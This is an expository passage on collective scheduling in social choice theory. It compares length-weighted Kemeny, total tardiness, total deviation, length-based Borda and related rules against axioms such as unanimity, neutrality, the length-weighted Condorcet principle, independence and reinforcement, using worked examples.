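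The gap between 3,096 and 3,118 is small because the groups are nearly balanced, and the one extra voter in the middle group accounts for all 22 units of it. With only seven voters, in groups of 2, 3 and 2, the same schedule alone has the lowest deviation, 234, compared with 243 for the best schedule that respects unanimity.

In this example the voters agree that a short task should precede a long one. Durand and Pascual point out that reversing every ballot also reverses the best schedule. All voters then place the long task *c* before the short task *e*, but the best schedule puts *e* first. Total deviation can therefore break unanimity whether the voters agree to put the short task or the long task first.

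With only two voters, a rule that minimises total deviation can violate an order they agree on only through a tie. Durand shows that either voter's ballot has the least possible total deviation in the two-voter case, and each ballot respects every order on which the voters agree.

### Agreements that survive

Length-weighted Kemeny always respects unanimity when the voters agree to put the shorter task first, or when the two tasks are equally long. Durand and Pascual prove this with the exchange argument. Suppose that every voter places *a* before *b*, and the schedule runs *b*, then *c*, then *a*. A voter can place *c* in three ways, and these are the costs of the disagreements that involve *c*:

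| Order in the ballot | Cost with *b, c, a* | Cost with *a, c, b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a, b, c* | length of *c* | length of *c* |
| *a, c, b* | length of *b* + length of *c* | 0 |
| *c, a, b* | length of *b* | length of *a* |

If *a* is no longer than *b*, the exchange never increases any of these costs. It also removes every voter's disagreement with the order of *a* and *b*, so the total always falls. If *a* is longer, the exchange can increase a cost, as the last row shows, because each voter who wants *c* before both tasks now waits for the long task instead of the short one.

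For total tardiness, the result is a little weaker. If everyone agrees to put the shorter task first, at least one best schedule does so. The exchange brings the tasks in between forward or leaves them where they are, and the combined tardiness of *a* and *b* does not rise, by the same convexity argument as for equal lengths. (Durand and Pascual's proof compares the tardiness of single tasks, which does not always work, since *a* can be later in *b*'s old place than *b* was. Adding the two together repairs the proof.)

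Total deviation gives a weaker guarantee. When two tasks have equal length, at least one of its best schedules keeps the order that every voter agrees on, because swapping the two tasks doesn't move any others. The 88-voter example shows that this can fail when the task everyone puts first is the shorter one.

Length-based Borda, which scores each task by the total length of the tasks after it, satisfies unanimity. If a voter puts *a* before *b*, then *b* and everything after it come after *a*, so *a* scores more than *b* on that ballot. When all voters agree on this order, *a* has the higher total score and goes first.

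The weakest form of unanimity applies when all voters agree on the entire schedule. If all ballots are identical, returning that ballot gives zero tardiness, deviation and disagreement, and any other schedule gives more of each. Only the ballot's schedule has zero tardiness, because a schedule with no late task must end with the ballot's last task; any other task would be late if it finished last. The same reasoning fixes the second-to-last task, and so on back to the first.

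Only total lateness fails this test. If every voter wants a two-day task before a one-day task, it still schedules the one-day task first.

| Rule | All put the shorter task first | Equal lengths | All put the longer task first | Identical ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted Kemeny | respected | respected | can fail | respected |
| Total tardiness | in at least one best schedule | in at least one best schedule | can fail | respected |
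| Total deviation | can fail | in at least one best schedule | can fail | respected |
| Total lateness | respected | in at least one best schedule | always fails | can fail |
| Length-based Borda | respected | respected | respected | respected |

### Outcome efficiency

A rule can violate pairwise unanimity and still satisfy outcome efficiency. Any rule that minimises the sum of voters' costs satisfies outcome efficiency, as long as the same costs measure voters' satisfaction. If another schedule gave one voter a lower cost and no voter a higher cost, its total would be lower, and the rule would have chosen it.

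In the example with lengths 20, 5 and 1, the schedule 2,3,1 has a cost of 6 for the first voter and 1 for the second, while 2,1,3 has costs of 10 and 0. Each schedule is better for one voter, so neither dominates the other. Both are efficient, but only 2,1,3 respects unanimity.

A schedule that respects unanimity can also be inefficient. Add a fourth task of length 1 directly after task 3 on both ballots, so that the voters submit 1,3,4,2 and 2,1,3,4. The schedule 1,2,3,4 respects every order on which they agree, and its tardiness is 10 for the first voter and 20 for the second. The schedule 2,3,4,1 puts task 1 after tasks 3 and 4, although both voters want it before them, but it lowers tardiness for both voters, to 7 and 2.

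Whether a schedule is efficient depends on the measure. In the three-task example, 2,3,1 is efficient by tardiness but inefficient by deviation, because its deviations for the voters are 42 and 21, while those of 2,1,3 are 31 and 0. Total lateness is an extreme case, because it is efficient by its own measure even when it reverses a schedule that all voters submitted. A proof of efficiency is therefore convincing only to the extent that voters care about the measure it uses.

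Minimising the worst-off voter's tardiness does not guarantee an efficient schedule. The maximum-tardiness rule ties 2,3,1 with 3,2,1 because the first voter's tardiness is 6 in both. But 3,2,1 is inefficient, since the second voter's tardiness is 2 in that schedule and only 1 in the other. At least one of the tied schedules is always efficient, and a sensible tie-break can select it.

### How much delay unanimity can cost

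In the three-task example, respecting unanimity raises total tardiness from 7 to 10. Pascual and colleagues prove that for any number, however large, there is a profile in which every schedule that respects unanimity has more than that many times the minimum tardiness.

The proof enlarges the three-task example. Choose a whole number *x*, and take one long task of length *x*², one medium task of length *x*, and *x* short tasks of length 1. There are two voters:

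- first voter: long task, short tasks, medium task
- second voter: medium task, long task, short tasks

Both place the long task before all the short ones and list the short ones in the same order. In a schedule that respects this, only the position of the medium task can vary.

Suppose the medium task goes first. The second voter is then fully satisfied. For the first voter, the long task and all *x* short tasks are each *x* units late, which gives a total of (*x* + 1) × *x* = *x*² + *x*.

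Suppose instead that the long task goes first, followed by *i* short tasks, the medium task and the other short tasks. The second voter wanted the medium task first, so it is *x*² + *i* units late for that voter. For the first voter, the *x* − *i* short tasks after the medium one are each *x* units late. The total is *x*² + *i* + (*x* − *i*) × *x*, which is smallest when *i* equals *x*, where it is again *x*² + *x*.

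Now ignore unanimity and run the medium task, then the short tasks, then the long task. Only the long task is late, by 2*x* for the first voter and by *x* for the second, so the total is 3*x*. Dividing *x*² + *x* by 3*x* gives

(*x* + 1) / 3

which grows without limit. With *x* = 29, the long task takes 841 days, and unanimity multiplies the total tardiness by 10. With *x* = 299 the factor is 100.

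The result also holds for maximum tardiness. Respecting unanimity leaves one voter with tardiness of at least *x*², while the other schedule keeps both voters at 2*x* or less. The same ballots give a similar result for length-weighted Kemeny. The lowest score for a schedule that respects unanimity is again *x*² + *x*, but running the short tasks, then the medium task, then the long one scores only 4*x*.

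The loss can reach a large factor only when there are many short tasks. With a single short task of length 1 and a medium task of length *m*, the same arrangement gives 2*m* against *m* + 2, a ratio always below two. With many short tasks, one long task can delay them all, and each delay adds to the total.

For total deviation, the cost of unanimity does have a limit. Durand and Pascual prove that deviation is a true distance. It is symmetric, and going from one schedule to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Let S be the best schedule, and let its total deviation be D. For any two ballots V and W,

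D(V, W) ≤ D(V, S) + D(S, W)

With *v* voters, summing this inequality over all ordered pairs of ballots gives at most 2*v*D on the right. The left side is the sum of the ballots' total deviations, so their average is at most 2D. The best ballot is at least as good as the average, and every ballot respects all unanimous pairs, so some schedule that respects unanimity has at most twice the minimum total deviation.

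The argument fails for tardiness because tardiness is not symmetric. Wrongly putting a long task ahead of a short one causes more delay than the opposite mistake. The loss from respecting unanimity is acceptable when voters have preferred dates, but it can be extremely large when they just want everything done early.

### Is unanimity worth keeping?

Durand and Pascual give one reason to keep the unanimity axiom. If all voters schedule one task before another, the second may depend on the first. For example, a city has to lay pipes before it resurfaces the street above them. A rule that respects unanimity preserves any such order that appears on every ballot, while a rule that violates it can return a schedule that is impossible to carry out.

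Unanimity is unreliable evidence of a dependency, though, in both small and large groups. When *v* voters order tasks at random, they all agree on a given pair with probability 1/2^(*v*−1). Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, so five such voters would agree on about 12 of them by chance. In a large electorate, one careless ballot can hide a real dependency. An organiser who knows that the pipes must come first should enter this as a constraint rather than wait for the voters to reveal it.

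Pascual and colleagues defend breaking unanimity as a way to reach a compromise on other tasks. Suppose that a long task takes 30 days and ten short ones take a day each. Two voters both put the long task first but want the short tasks in opposite orders. If the long task goes first, the short tasks cause at least 25 days of tardiness, counting both voters. The short task that runs last adds nine of those days. For example, if one voter wanted that task first, it is nine days late for that voter and on time for the other. Going backward from there, the four short tasks before it add at least seven, five, three and one days. The most even division of the 25 days gives one voter 12 and the other 13.

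If the long task goes last, the short tasks all finish by day 10, well before either voter expected. Only the long task is late, by ten days for both voters. Total tardiness therefore puts the long task last, even though both voters put it first, and both have less tardiness than under the even division.

Whether this is a good compromise depends on why the voters put the long task first. If the long task is a hospital wing and the short tasks are flower beds, the voters would probably reject the compromise, but the formula counts a day's delay as equally bad for either.

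Voters know the lengths, so they may put a short task before a long one merely because it causes little delay. That can't explain why they would put a long task first, so agreement on that order is better evidence that the long task is important or has to come first. Yet total tardiness and length-weighted Kemeny can override this agreement, while they preserve agreement to put the short task first.

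### Unanimous pairs as constraints

One remedy is to make every unanimous pair a constraint and choose the best schedule that satisfies all of them. The constraints can't contradict each other, because every ballot satisfies them all. In the three main examples, this raises total tardiness from 7 to 10, the length-weighted Kemeny cost from 850 to 1,000, and total deviation from 3,096 to 3,118.

Durand and Pascual observe that a search for a schedule with the least tardiness can skip every schedule that contradicts a unanimous preference for a shorter task first. For total deviation, the same applies to tasks of equal length. Enforcing these preferences leaves fewer schedules to examine without making the result worse. Under total tardiness and length-weighted Kemeny, enforcing a unanimous preference can worsen the result only when voters put the longer task first. An organiser could therefore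 compute the best schedule with and without those constraints and decide whether respecting the agreement justifies the difference.

Besides adding delay, imposing all the constraints can sacrifice outcome efficiency. In the example with the ten short tasks, the constrained rule may return the schedule in which the voters lose 12 and 13 days, although they would lose only ten each if the long task came last.

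The constrained rule can also violate reinforcement, which total tardiness satisfies on its own. Let the first group be the two voters from the three-task example. They agree that task 1 precedes task 3, and under that constraint the rule returns 2,1,3. In the second group, 21 voters submit 2,1,3 and one submits 2,3,1. They don't all agree on the order of tasks 1 and 3, so that constraint doesn't apply, but the rule still returns 2,1,3, which has a total tardiness of 20 against 21 for 2,3,1. When the groups vote together, the one dissenting ballot removes the first group's constraint. Total tardiness is now 30 for 2,1,3 and 28 for 2,3,1, so the combined electorate gets a schedule that neither group chose.

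## Majority rule and equal treatment of unequal items

Voters disagree about the order of most pairs of tasks, so a rule must specify how much support a task needs to be placed before the other. Majority rule sets the threshold at half of the votes for both tasks. The length-weighted Condorcet principle sets a lower threshold for the shorter task and a higher one for the longer task. This conflicts with neutrality, the axiom that a rule must treat all items equally.

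### Where the threshold comes from

Pascual and colleagues derive the threshold by swapping two neighbouring tasks, *a* of length *p* and *b* of length *q*. Because the tasks are neighbours, the swap moves no other task. Of *v* voters, *k* want *a* first and the other *v* − *k* want *b* first.

- If *a* goes first, *b* waits *p* days longer, against the wishes of *v* − *k* voters. The total is (*v* − *k*) × *p* voter-days.
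- If *b* goes first, *a* waits *q* days longer, against the wishes of *k* voters. The total is *k* × *q* voter-days.

Putting *a* first is at least as good when *k* × *q* ≥ (*v* − *k*) × *p*. Rearranging this gives

*k* / *v* ≥ *p* / (*p* + *q*)

If one task takes one day and another takes nine, the short task needs 10% of the votes to go first and the long one needs 90%. Suppose 20 of 100 voters want the short task first. Starting with it delays the other 80 voters by one day each, or 80 voter-days in total, while starting with the long task delays the 20 voters by nine days each, or 180 voter-days. The short task therefore goes first. The two orders are equally good when exactly ten voters want the short task first, because each then causes 90 voter-days of delay.

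A task *beats* another if it reaches its threshold against that task. The two thresholds add up to 100%, so at least one task in each pair beats the other, and both do only when the vote falls exactly on the threshold. The principle then requires both orders at once, which is impossible. Since the principle constrains a rule only if some schedule satisfies it for every pair, a single exact tie removes the constraint for the whole profile. This happens in the earlier example with five ballots and lengths 2, 4 and 1, where four of the five voters want task 2 before task 3 and task 2's threshold is exactly four-fifths.

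### Rules that follow the principle

Length-weighted Kemeny follows the principle because its penalties are the delays used in the derivation. Every schedule must put each pair of tasks in one order or the other, so no schedule's total penalty can be lower than the sum of each pair's smaller penalty. A schedule that satisfies the principle for every pair reaches this minimum, because it puts each pair in the order with the smaller penalty. Such a schedule has no exact ties, so any other schedule has a larger total, and the rule must return only the schedule that satisfies the principle.

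Durand and Pascual prove the same result by swapping adjacent tasks. Suppose the best schedule put *a* before *b* although *b* clearly beats *a*. Each task from *a* to *b* would have to beat the next, since otherwise swapping those two would lower the penalty. Together with *b*'s win over *a*, these wins would form a cycle, so no schedule could satisfy the principle.

Pascual and colleagues adapt two older voting methods that also follow the principle:

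- **Length-weighted Copeland.** A task scores one point for every task it beats, and the schedule runs from the highest score to the lowest.
- **Iterative length-weighted minimax.** A task's shortfall against another is the number of votes it lacks to reach its threshold, or zero if it reaches it. The task whose largest shortfall is smallest goes first. The method then deletes this task from all ballots and repeats the procedure with the rest.

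If a schedule satisfies the principle for every pair, its first task beats all the others, its second beats all but the first, and so on. Ranking the tasks by Copeland score therefore gives the same order. Under minimax, the first task is the only one without a shortfall. Deleting it leaves the second task as the only one without a shortfall, and so on through the schedule.

Neither method searches all possible schedules, so both stay fast with many tasks. In the earlier tests on three real and two artificial sets of rankings, length-weighted Copeland was the Condorcet method that stayed within about 3% of the smallest total tardiness. It did less well for the worst-off voter, whose tardiness was 21% to 28% above the minimum in four of the five data sets and 1% above in the fifth.

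### Rules that follow it only for two tasks

With two tasks, total tardiness and length-based Borda also put the tasks in the order that the principle requires. Total tardiness is the sum of the same delays used in the derivation. Under length-based Borda, *a* scores *k* × *q* and *b* scores (*v* − *k*) × *p*, which are the same two numbers compared in the derivation.

With three tasks, the total-tardiness rule can violate the principle even if all lengths are 1. The rule then chooses the same rankings as the footrule, so the five ballots that separated Kemeny from the footrule at the start (one *abc*, two *acb* and two *bca*) are a counterexample. Every threshold is one half, so the principle requires the majority ranking *abc*, which has a total tardiness of 6. The rule returns *acb*, whose total is only 5.

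The two calculations differ when *b* and *c* are swapped. According to the derivation, moving *c* ahead of *b* adds a day of tardiness for each of three voters and removes a day for each of two. For the two *bca* voters, however, both tasks are already late in *abc*. The swap makes *b* a day later and *c* a day earlier, so their total tardiness does not change. The swap therefore adds a day for only one voter and removes a day for each of two. The derivation omits the *bca* voters' gain on *c* because it counts only the delay to the task that a voter wanted first.

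Length-based Borda can violate the principle when a short task has modest support. Take the earlier example with two 100-day tasks *a* and *b* and a one-day task *s*, but let 39 voters submit *abs*, 37 *bas*, 12 *sab* and 12 *sba*. Task *s* needs about 1% of the votes to be placed before either long task, and it has 24%. Task *a* beats *b* by 51 votes to 49, so the principle requires *sab*. The Borda scores are 5,176 for *a*, 4,976 for *b* and 4,800 for *s*, so the rule returns *abs*.

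### Cycles between two equal blocs

When all items have the same length, a cycle of clear majorities needs at least three blocs of voters, because two blocs of equal size either agree on a pair or tie. When lengths differ, two blocs can produce such a cycle.

Let *a* have length 1, *b* length 10 and *c* length 2. Of 100 voters, 50 submit *cba* and 50 submit *bac*.

| Pair | Support | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
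| *b* before *a* | 100% | 91% |
| *a* before *c* | 50% | 33% |
| *c* before *b* | 50% | 17% |

Each of the three tasks beats the next, and the last beats the first. No schedule can match all three pairwise results, so the principle does not constrain the schedule, even for the pair on which everyone agrees.

Such cycles always involve an agreement to put a longer task first. When two equal blocs disagree about a pair, the shorter task wins because its threshold is below one half. If the blocs also put the shorter task first whenever they agreed, every step around the cycle would lead to a task at least as long as the last. Any step on which they disagreed would lead to a strictly longer task, unless the pair was tied, so the cycle could not return to its starting point.

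Pascual and colleagues turned to the Condorcet principle after finding that total tardiness violates pairwise unanimity, and they describe the principle as the stronger property. That is true when some schedule satisfies the principle for every pair, since a unanimous vote meets any threshold. When there is a cycle, a rule can follow the principle and still reverse a unanimous order.

On these ballots, the largest shortfalls under iterative minimax are 9.1 votes for *a*, 16.7 for *c* and 33.3 for *b*. The rule therefore returns *acb*, which puts *a* before *b* although all 100 voters want the opposite. No voter supports *a* against *b*, but *a* needed only 9.1 votes, so its shortfall cannot be larger. Because the rule measures defeats in missing votes, even a unanimous defeat of a short task counts as small.

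Length-weighted Copeland gives all three tasks one point. But if both blocs add another task of length 2 directly after *c*, *a* scores two points and *b* still scores one, so this method also puts *a* ahead of *b*, reversing the unanimous order.

Length-weighted Kemeny in effect multiplies each shortfall by the combined length of the two tasks. Putting *a* before *b* then adds 9.1 × 11 = 100 more to the penalty than the opposite order, while putting *c* before *a* adds only 16.7 × 3 = 50 more. The rule therefore breaks the cycle by putting *c* before *a* and returns *cba*, which respects unanimity. With enough tasks like *c*, as in the seven-task example, it also reverses the unanimous order.

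If all voters place task *x* before task *y*, and *x* is no longer than *y*, then length-weighted Copeland also places *x* before *y*. Any voter who places *y* before a third task *z* also places *x* before *z*, so *x* has at least as much support against *z* as *y* has. The threshold for *x* to beat *z* is also no higher than the threshold for *y*. Hence *x* beats every other task that *y* beats, and it beats *y* as well, so it has the higher score. When *x* is longer than *y*, it still has at least as much support against *z* but faces a higher threshold, so the argument fails.

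### No neutral rule can follow the principle

Under a neutral rule, swapping two tasks in every ballot swaps them in the outcome. An example with two tasks and three voters shows that no neutral rule can follow the length-weighted Condorcet principle. Let the short task have length 1 and the long task length 3, so that their thresholds are one quarter and three quarters.

1. One voter wants the short task first and two want the long one first. The short task has a third of the votes and reaches its threshold. The long task has two thirds and does not. The principle requires the short task to go first.
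2. Now exchange the tasks in every ballot. Two voters want the short task first and one wants the long one first. The short task again reaches its threshold and the long one does not, so the principle again requires the short task to go first.

A neutral rule that puts the short task first in step 1 must put the long task first in step 2. Returning both orders as tied would be neutral, but the principle allows only one of them.

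In the first paper on collective schedules, Pascual and colleagues conjectured that no rule satisfying both neutrality and reinforcement can follow the principle. This proof by Durand and Pascual settled the conjecture by using the two-task example to show that no neutral rule can follow it, with or without reinforcement.

A theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952 makes the result less surprising. As *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) presents it, majority voting is the only rule for two options that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and weak positive responsiveness. The last condition means that if a winning or tied option gains a supporter, it wins alone.

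To prove this by contradiction, suppose that option A wins or ties against option B with one vote out of three. If one of B's voters switches to A, A has two votes and must win alone. But the new ballots are the original ones with A and B exchanged, so anonymity and neutrality require B, which now has one vote, to win or tie, contradicting the conclusion that A wins alone.

A rule with unequal thresholds must therefore violate at least one of May's conditions. The length-weighted threshold treats voters alike and responds whenever a voter changes sides at a tie, so it violates neutrality. A high threshold does not by itself violate neutrality. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) includes a version of May's theorem for quota rules, under which an option needs a fixed share of the votes. A two-thirds quota is neutral if it applies to both options, but a constitution that requires two thirds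 to amend its text and not to keep it favours the status quo.

### Symmetric distances

A large family of rules fails for a related reason. Like Kemeny and the footrule, these rules return the schedule with the smallest total distance from the ballots. Distance is symmetric, so schedule A is as far from schedule B as B is from A. Two tasks allow only two schedules, so every voter who does not get the preferred one is the same distance from the result. The total is then smallest when the fewest voters are disappointed, so all these rules reduce to majority rule. In step 1 above, they put the long task first, but the principle requires the short task to go first.

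This result holds even if the distance takes account of lengths. For example, if tasks of lengths 1 and 3 are scheduled in the opposite order to the one a voter prefers, the total deviation is four days whichever task goes first. The argument depends only on symmetry, so it also covers squared deviation, another measure that Pascual and colleagues list. The squared deviation is 3² + 1² = 10 in both cases. Tardiness and the length-weighted Kemeny penalty avoid the problem because they are not symmetric. The penalty is one day if the short task is wrongly put first and three days if the long task is.

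A rule can break the principle without being neutral. Total deviation is neutral for two tasks, where it is majority rule, but not for three. Durand and Pascual show this lack of neutrality with six tasks and 400 voters, but the five ballots with lengths 2, 4 and 1 are enough. Two voters submit 2,1,3, two submit 1,2,3 and one submits 3,2,1, and total deviation returns 2,1,3. If every voter swaps tasks 2 and 3, a neutral rule must return 3,1,2. Total deviation instead returns 1,3,2, which has a total deviation of 16, compared with 17 for 3,1,2.

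The first four voters are evenly split in both profiles, so the fifth voter decides. Before the exchange, 2,1,3 is 8 days from the fifth ballot and 1,2,3 is 12 days from it. After the exchange, 3,1,2 is 11 days away and 1,3,2 is 10. Exchanging a four-day task and a one-day task also moves the task between them, so the distances change in a way that swapping two names alone would not cause.

### How much delay neutrality can cost

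Neutrality can also cause an unlimited amount of avoidable delay. Let the short task have length 1 and the long one length *k*, with three voters as before. These are the total tardiness figures in days:

| Ballots | Short task first | Long task first |
|---|---|---|
| One voter wants the short task first, two the long | 2 | *k* |
| Two voters want the short task first, one the long | 1 | 2*k* |

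A neutral rule must return the schedule with the long task first for at least one of these profiles, alone or in a tie. If it does so for the first profile, total tardiness is *k*/2 times the minimum. For the second, it is 2*k* times the minimum. With a long task of 300 days, the factor is therefore at least 150. (Durand and Pascual's proof for neutral rules interchanges the numbers of voters, but the conclusion stands because *k* can be as large as we like.)

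Rules that minimise a symmetric distance follow the majority in the first profile, so the total tardiness of their schedules can also exceed the minimum by any factor. The total tardiness rule always returns a schedule with the least tardiness, so it cannot be neutral. Pairwise unanimity can increase tardiness this much only when a long task can delay many short ones, whereas neutrality can do so with just one short task.

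### Equal-length neutrality

Durand and Pascual propose requiring neutrality only between tasks of the same length. Total tardiness, total deviation and length-weighted Kemeny all satisfy this weaker axiom. Exchanging two equally long tasks in a ballot exchanges their completion times and changes no other task's completion time. If we make the same exchange in a schedule, its tardiness, deviation and length-weighted penalties stay the same. The best schedules for the new ballots are therefore the old best schedules with the two tasks exchanged.

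As with ordinary neutrality, this holds only if the rule returns all its best schedules instead of breaking ties.

| Rule | Length-weighted Condorcet principle | Neutrality | Equal-length neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | no | yes | yes |
| Length-weighted Kemeny | yes | no | yes |
| Length-weighted Copeland | yes | no | yes |
| Iterative length-weighted minimax | yes | no | yes |
| Total tardiness | no | no | yes |
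| Total deviation | no | no | yes |
| Length-based Borda | no | no | yes |
| Total lateness | no | no | yes |

Every rule in the table satisfies the axiom, even total lateness, which ignores the ballots, so the axiom excludes very little. If no two tasks have the same length, it imposes no condition, and even a rule that always put the library first because it is the library would satisfy it. A stronger axiom would rule this out by requiring that when two tasks exchange both their lengths and their places in every ballot, they also exchange places in the outcome, since only their names have changed. All the rules in the table satisfy this version too, because their formulas use ballots and lengths but not names.

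### Bias or fair accounting?

The argument for unequal thresholds is that they follow from counting each voter's days equally. With tasks of lengths 1 and 9, majority rule gives a voter who would wait nine days the same weight as a voter who would wait one. Neutrality prevents favouritism based on features that should not matter, such as candidates' names, but length matters to people who have to wait.

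This defence depends on adding up small delays across many people. If one task takes 100 days and the other takes one day, the short task needs just under 1% of the votes to go first, so a single voter can overrule 99 others. Putting the long task first would make that voter wait 100 days, while putting the short task first would make the other 99 wait one day each, for a smaller total of 99 voter-days. Someone who thinks a one-day wait is trivial, or that 99 people should rarely have to give way to one, will not find this decisive.

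Small delays can also add up for the same people. Suppose there are thirty one-day tasks and one nine-day task. Of 100 voters, 89 want the long task first and 11 want it last, and all agree on the order of the short tasks. The 11 voters are enough to meet the 10% threshold for putting each short task before the long one, so the long task goes last. It finishes thirty days later than 89 voters wanted, a total delay of 2,670 voter-days. Starting with the long task would have delayed thirty tasks by nine days each for 11 voters, a total of 2,970. Putting the short tasks first therefore causes less total delay, but the long task's supporters wait thirty extra days, even though each pairwise comparison involves a delay of only one day for them.

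A more serious objection concerns what the ballots reveal. If a voter who knows the lengths and wants everything finished early still puts a nine-day task before a one-day task, that voter must think a day's delay to the long task is more than nine times as bad as a day's delay to the short one. The voter may care a great deal about the long task or not care about the short one, and the ballot does not show which.

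The threshold is exactly right if all voters care only about the task they put first, and all care equally about a day's delay to it. It is too high for the long task if a day's delay hurts that task's supporters more. If it hurts them nine times as much as it hurts the short task's supporters, the two sides balance at 50% and majority rule gives the better outcome. Unequal thresholds are therefore fair when the tasks are similar in kind, such as sections of the same cycle path, but harder to defend when they differ as much as the hospital wing and the flower beds in the earlier example.

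The answer also changes when voters do not want every task as early as possible. If a day early is as bad as a day late, the threshold for two tasks returns to one half. Pascual and colleagues mention a case where only earliness matters, because workers who share a series of jobs do not want to start any of them before their preferred times. If the short task goes first against a voter's wishes, it is nine days early, whereas the long task would be only one day early, so the long task now has the advantage.

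For a mixture of the two concerns, let a day early be *e* times as bad as a day late. Repeating the derivation with both costs gives a task of length *p* this threshold against a task of length *q*:

(*p* + *e* × *q*) / ((1 + *e*) × (*p* + *q*))

With lengths 1 and 9, the thresholds are as follows:

| What voters mind | Short task needs | Long task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only lateness | 10% | 90% |
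| Earliness half as much as lateness | 37% | 63% |
| Earliness and lateness equally | 50% | 50% |
| Only earliness | 90% | 10% |

An organiser who does not know whether voters welcome early completion therefore cannot tell from the lengths and ballots which task should have the lower threshold. Adding that question to the ballot would help the organiser decide.

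## Independence, and agreement between groups of voters

Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that accepts every profile of preferences over three or more items and always returns an ordering. If such a rule satisfies pairwise unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it has a dictator, a voter whose preferences it always follows.

Arrow's theorem still applies when a rule can use the tasks' lengths, which are absent from Arrow's setting. Suppose three tasks take 20, 5 and 1 days. As long as these lengths stay fixed, they are constants in the scheduling rule's formula, and the rule takes in rankings and returns a ranking. At most, the lengths can determine who the dictator is. For example, a rule that follows one resident's ranking when the longest task takes over a year, and another resident's otherwise, satisfies both axioms for every set of lengths.

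The theorem needs every profile to be possible, and any order can be reasonable even when voters know the lengths. A voter who wants everything early, but cares more about some tasks than others, should sort the tasks by importance divided by length in days. If the lengths are 20, 5 and 1 days and the importances are 60, 10 and 1, the ratios are 3, 2 and 1, so this voter would run the longest task first.

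### What each rule gives up

The total-lateness rule ignores the ballots, so it satisfies independence and has no dictator, but it gives up unanimity.

Under the thresholds of the length-weighted Condorcet principle, whether *a* beats *b* depends only on the lengths and on how each voter orders those two tasks, and a unanimous vote always wins. However, the pairwise results can form a cycle, even with two equal blocs of voters, so they do not always give an ordering.

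Length-based Borda always returns an ordering, respects unanimity and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, it must therefore violate independence for every set of three or more lengths. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, traces the idea of independence to Condorcet's attack on Borda's method, which used this example with 81 voters:

| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, Jack | 30 |
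| Peter, Jack, Paul | 1 |
| Paul, Peter, Jack | 29 |
| Paul, Jack, Peter | 10 |
| Jack, Peter, Paul | 10 |
| Jack, Paul, Peter | 1 |

Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40, but Borda's method gives Paul 109 points and Peter 101. Condorcet objected that the method uses comparisons with Jack to decide between Peter and Paul.

When items have lengths, the longer the third item is, the more its place in the ballots affects the order of the other two. Suppose Peter, Paul and Jack are tasks, and Peter and Paul take ten days each. If Jack takes one day, length-based Borda gives Peter 470 points and Paul 469, so Peter goes first. If Jack takes two days, Paul goes first, with 538 points to Peter's 530.

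Total tardiness also violates independence. With lengths 20, 5 and 1 and the ballots 1,3,2 and 2,1,3, it returns 2,3,1. If the first voter moves task 2 from last place to first, both voters submit 2,1,3 and the rule returns that order. Both voters put task 1 before task 3 in both profiles, but the collective order of these two tasks reverses. The same change reverses it under length-weighted Kemeny, which returns 3,2,1 for the first profile and 2,1,3 for the second. Total deviation violates independence because it includes the footrule as a special case.

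### Local independence

Because full independence is so strict, Young and his co-author Arthur Levenglick proposed a weaker condition, which electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* describes in two parts. Deleting the item ranked last in the outcome from all ballots must not change the order of the others, and neither must deleting the item ranked first. Equivalently, items in consecutive places in the outcome must keep their order when the rule considers only those items.

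Length-weighted Kemeny satisfies this condition because its cost is a sum over pairs. Let c(x, y) be the penalty for placing *x* before *y*, which is the length of *x* times the number of voters who want *y* first. If a schedule starts with *x* and continues with the order R, then

cost = sum over all other tasks y of c(x, y) + cost of R

The first part is the same whatever the order of the remaining tasks. If some other order of those tasks had a lower total penalty than R, putting *x* in front of it would improve the whole schedule. So if the whole schedule is optimal, R is optimal for the remaining tasks. Deleting *x* from the ballots leaves the penalties for all other pairs unchanged, so R is still optimal. The same argument works for the last task.

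After the deletion, other orders of the remaining tasks may be equally good, and a poorly chosen tie-break could pick one of them. For the condition to hold exactly, the rule must therefore return all its best schedules.

The ballots 1,3,2 and 2,1,3 show the limit of this protection. Length-weighted Kemeny returns 3,2,1. Without task 3 it returns 2,1, and without task 1 it returns 3,2, as local independence requires. But without task 2, the middle one, it returns 1,3, because both voters want task 1 before task 3.

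Total tardiness fails both parts of the condition on these ballots. It returns 2,3,1.

- Without task 1, the ballots are 3,2 and 2,3. Starting with task 3 causes one day of tardiness and starting with task 2 causes five, so the rule returns 3,2 and reverses the two tasks.
- Without task 2, both ballots are 1,3. The rule returns 1,3, again reversing the remaining tasks.

In the first case, the 20-day task pushed back the first voter's due dates for the other tasks. Task 3 was due on day 21 and task 2 on day 26, so neither was late for that voter in either order. Deleting the long task moves these dates to days 1 and 6, so task 3 is now late unless it goes first.

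Total deviation fails local independence on the five equal-length ballots from the start (one *abc*, two *acb* and two *bca*). The rule returns *acb*, but if we delete *a*, it returns *bc*, because three of the five voters want *b* before *c*. It also fails in the 88-voter example, where the lengths are unequal. There the rule puts *c* immediately before *e*, although every voter wants *e* before *c*. If local independence held, we could delete tasks from both ends until only *c* and *e* remained, and *c* would still come first. But with only those two tasks, total deviation puts *e* first, as every voter wants.

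This matters to an organiser who reruns the rule halfway through the work. Suppose a city adopts the schedule 2,3,1 and finishes task 2. If it deletes task 2 from the ballots and minimises total tardiness again, it gets 1,3 instead of the 3,1 it had planned. With length-weighted Kemeny, such a change can happen only when there are ties.

The city can also avoid the change under total tardiness by keeping the original due dates. On day 5, total tardiness against those dates is seven days if the city continues with 3,1 and ten if it switches to 1,3. This works in general because each task's tardiness or deviation depends only on its own completion time and due dates, so any reordering of the remaining tasks that improved the total would also have improved the original schedule.

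When an item with a length is removed, the gap it leaves in each ballot can be closed or left open. Total tardiness and total deviation violate the usual independence axiom, which closes the gap, but satisfy the version that leaves it open. For items without lengths, the usual definition closes the gap because only the order of the remaining items matters. For public works with dates that residents remember, leaving the gap open is often more sensible.

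### Reinforcement

Every rule that minimises a sum over voters satisfies reinforcement, because a schedule with the smallest total in each of two groups also has the smallest total when the groups vote together. This argument does not depend on lengths, so it applies to total tardiness, total deviation, total lateness and length-weighted Kemeny. Length-based Borda also satisfies reinforcement, because the two groups' scores add up.

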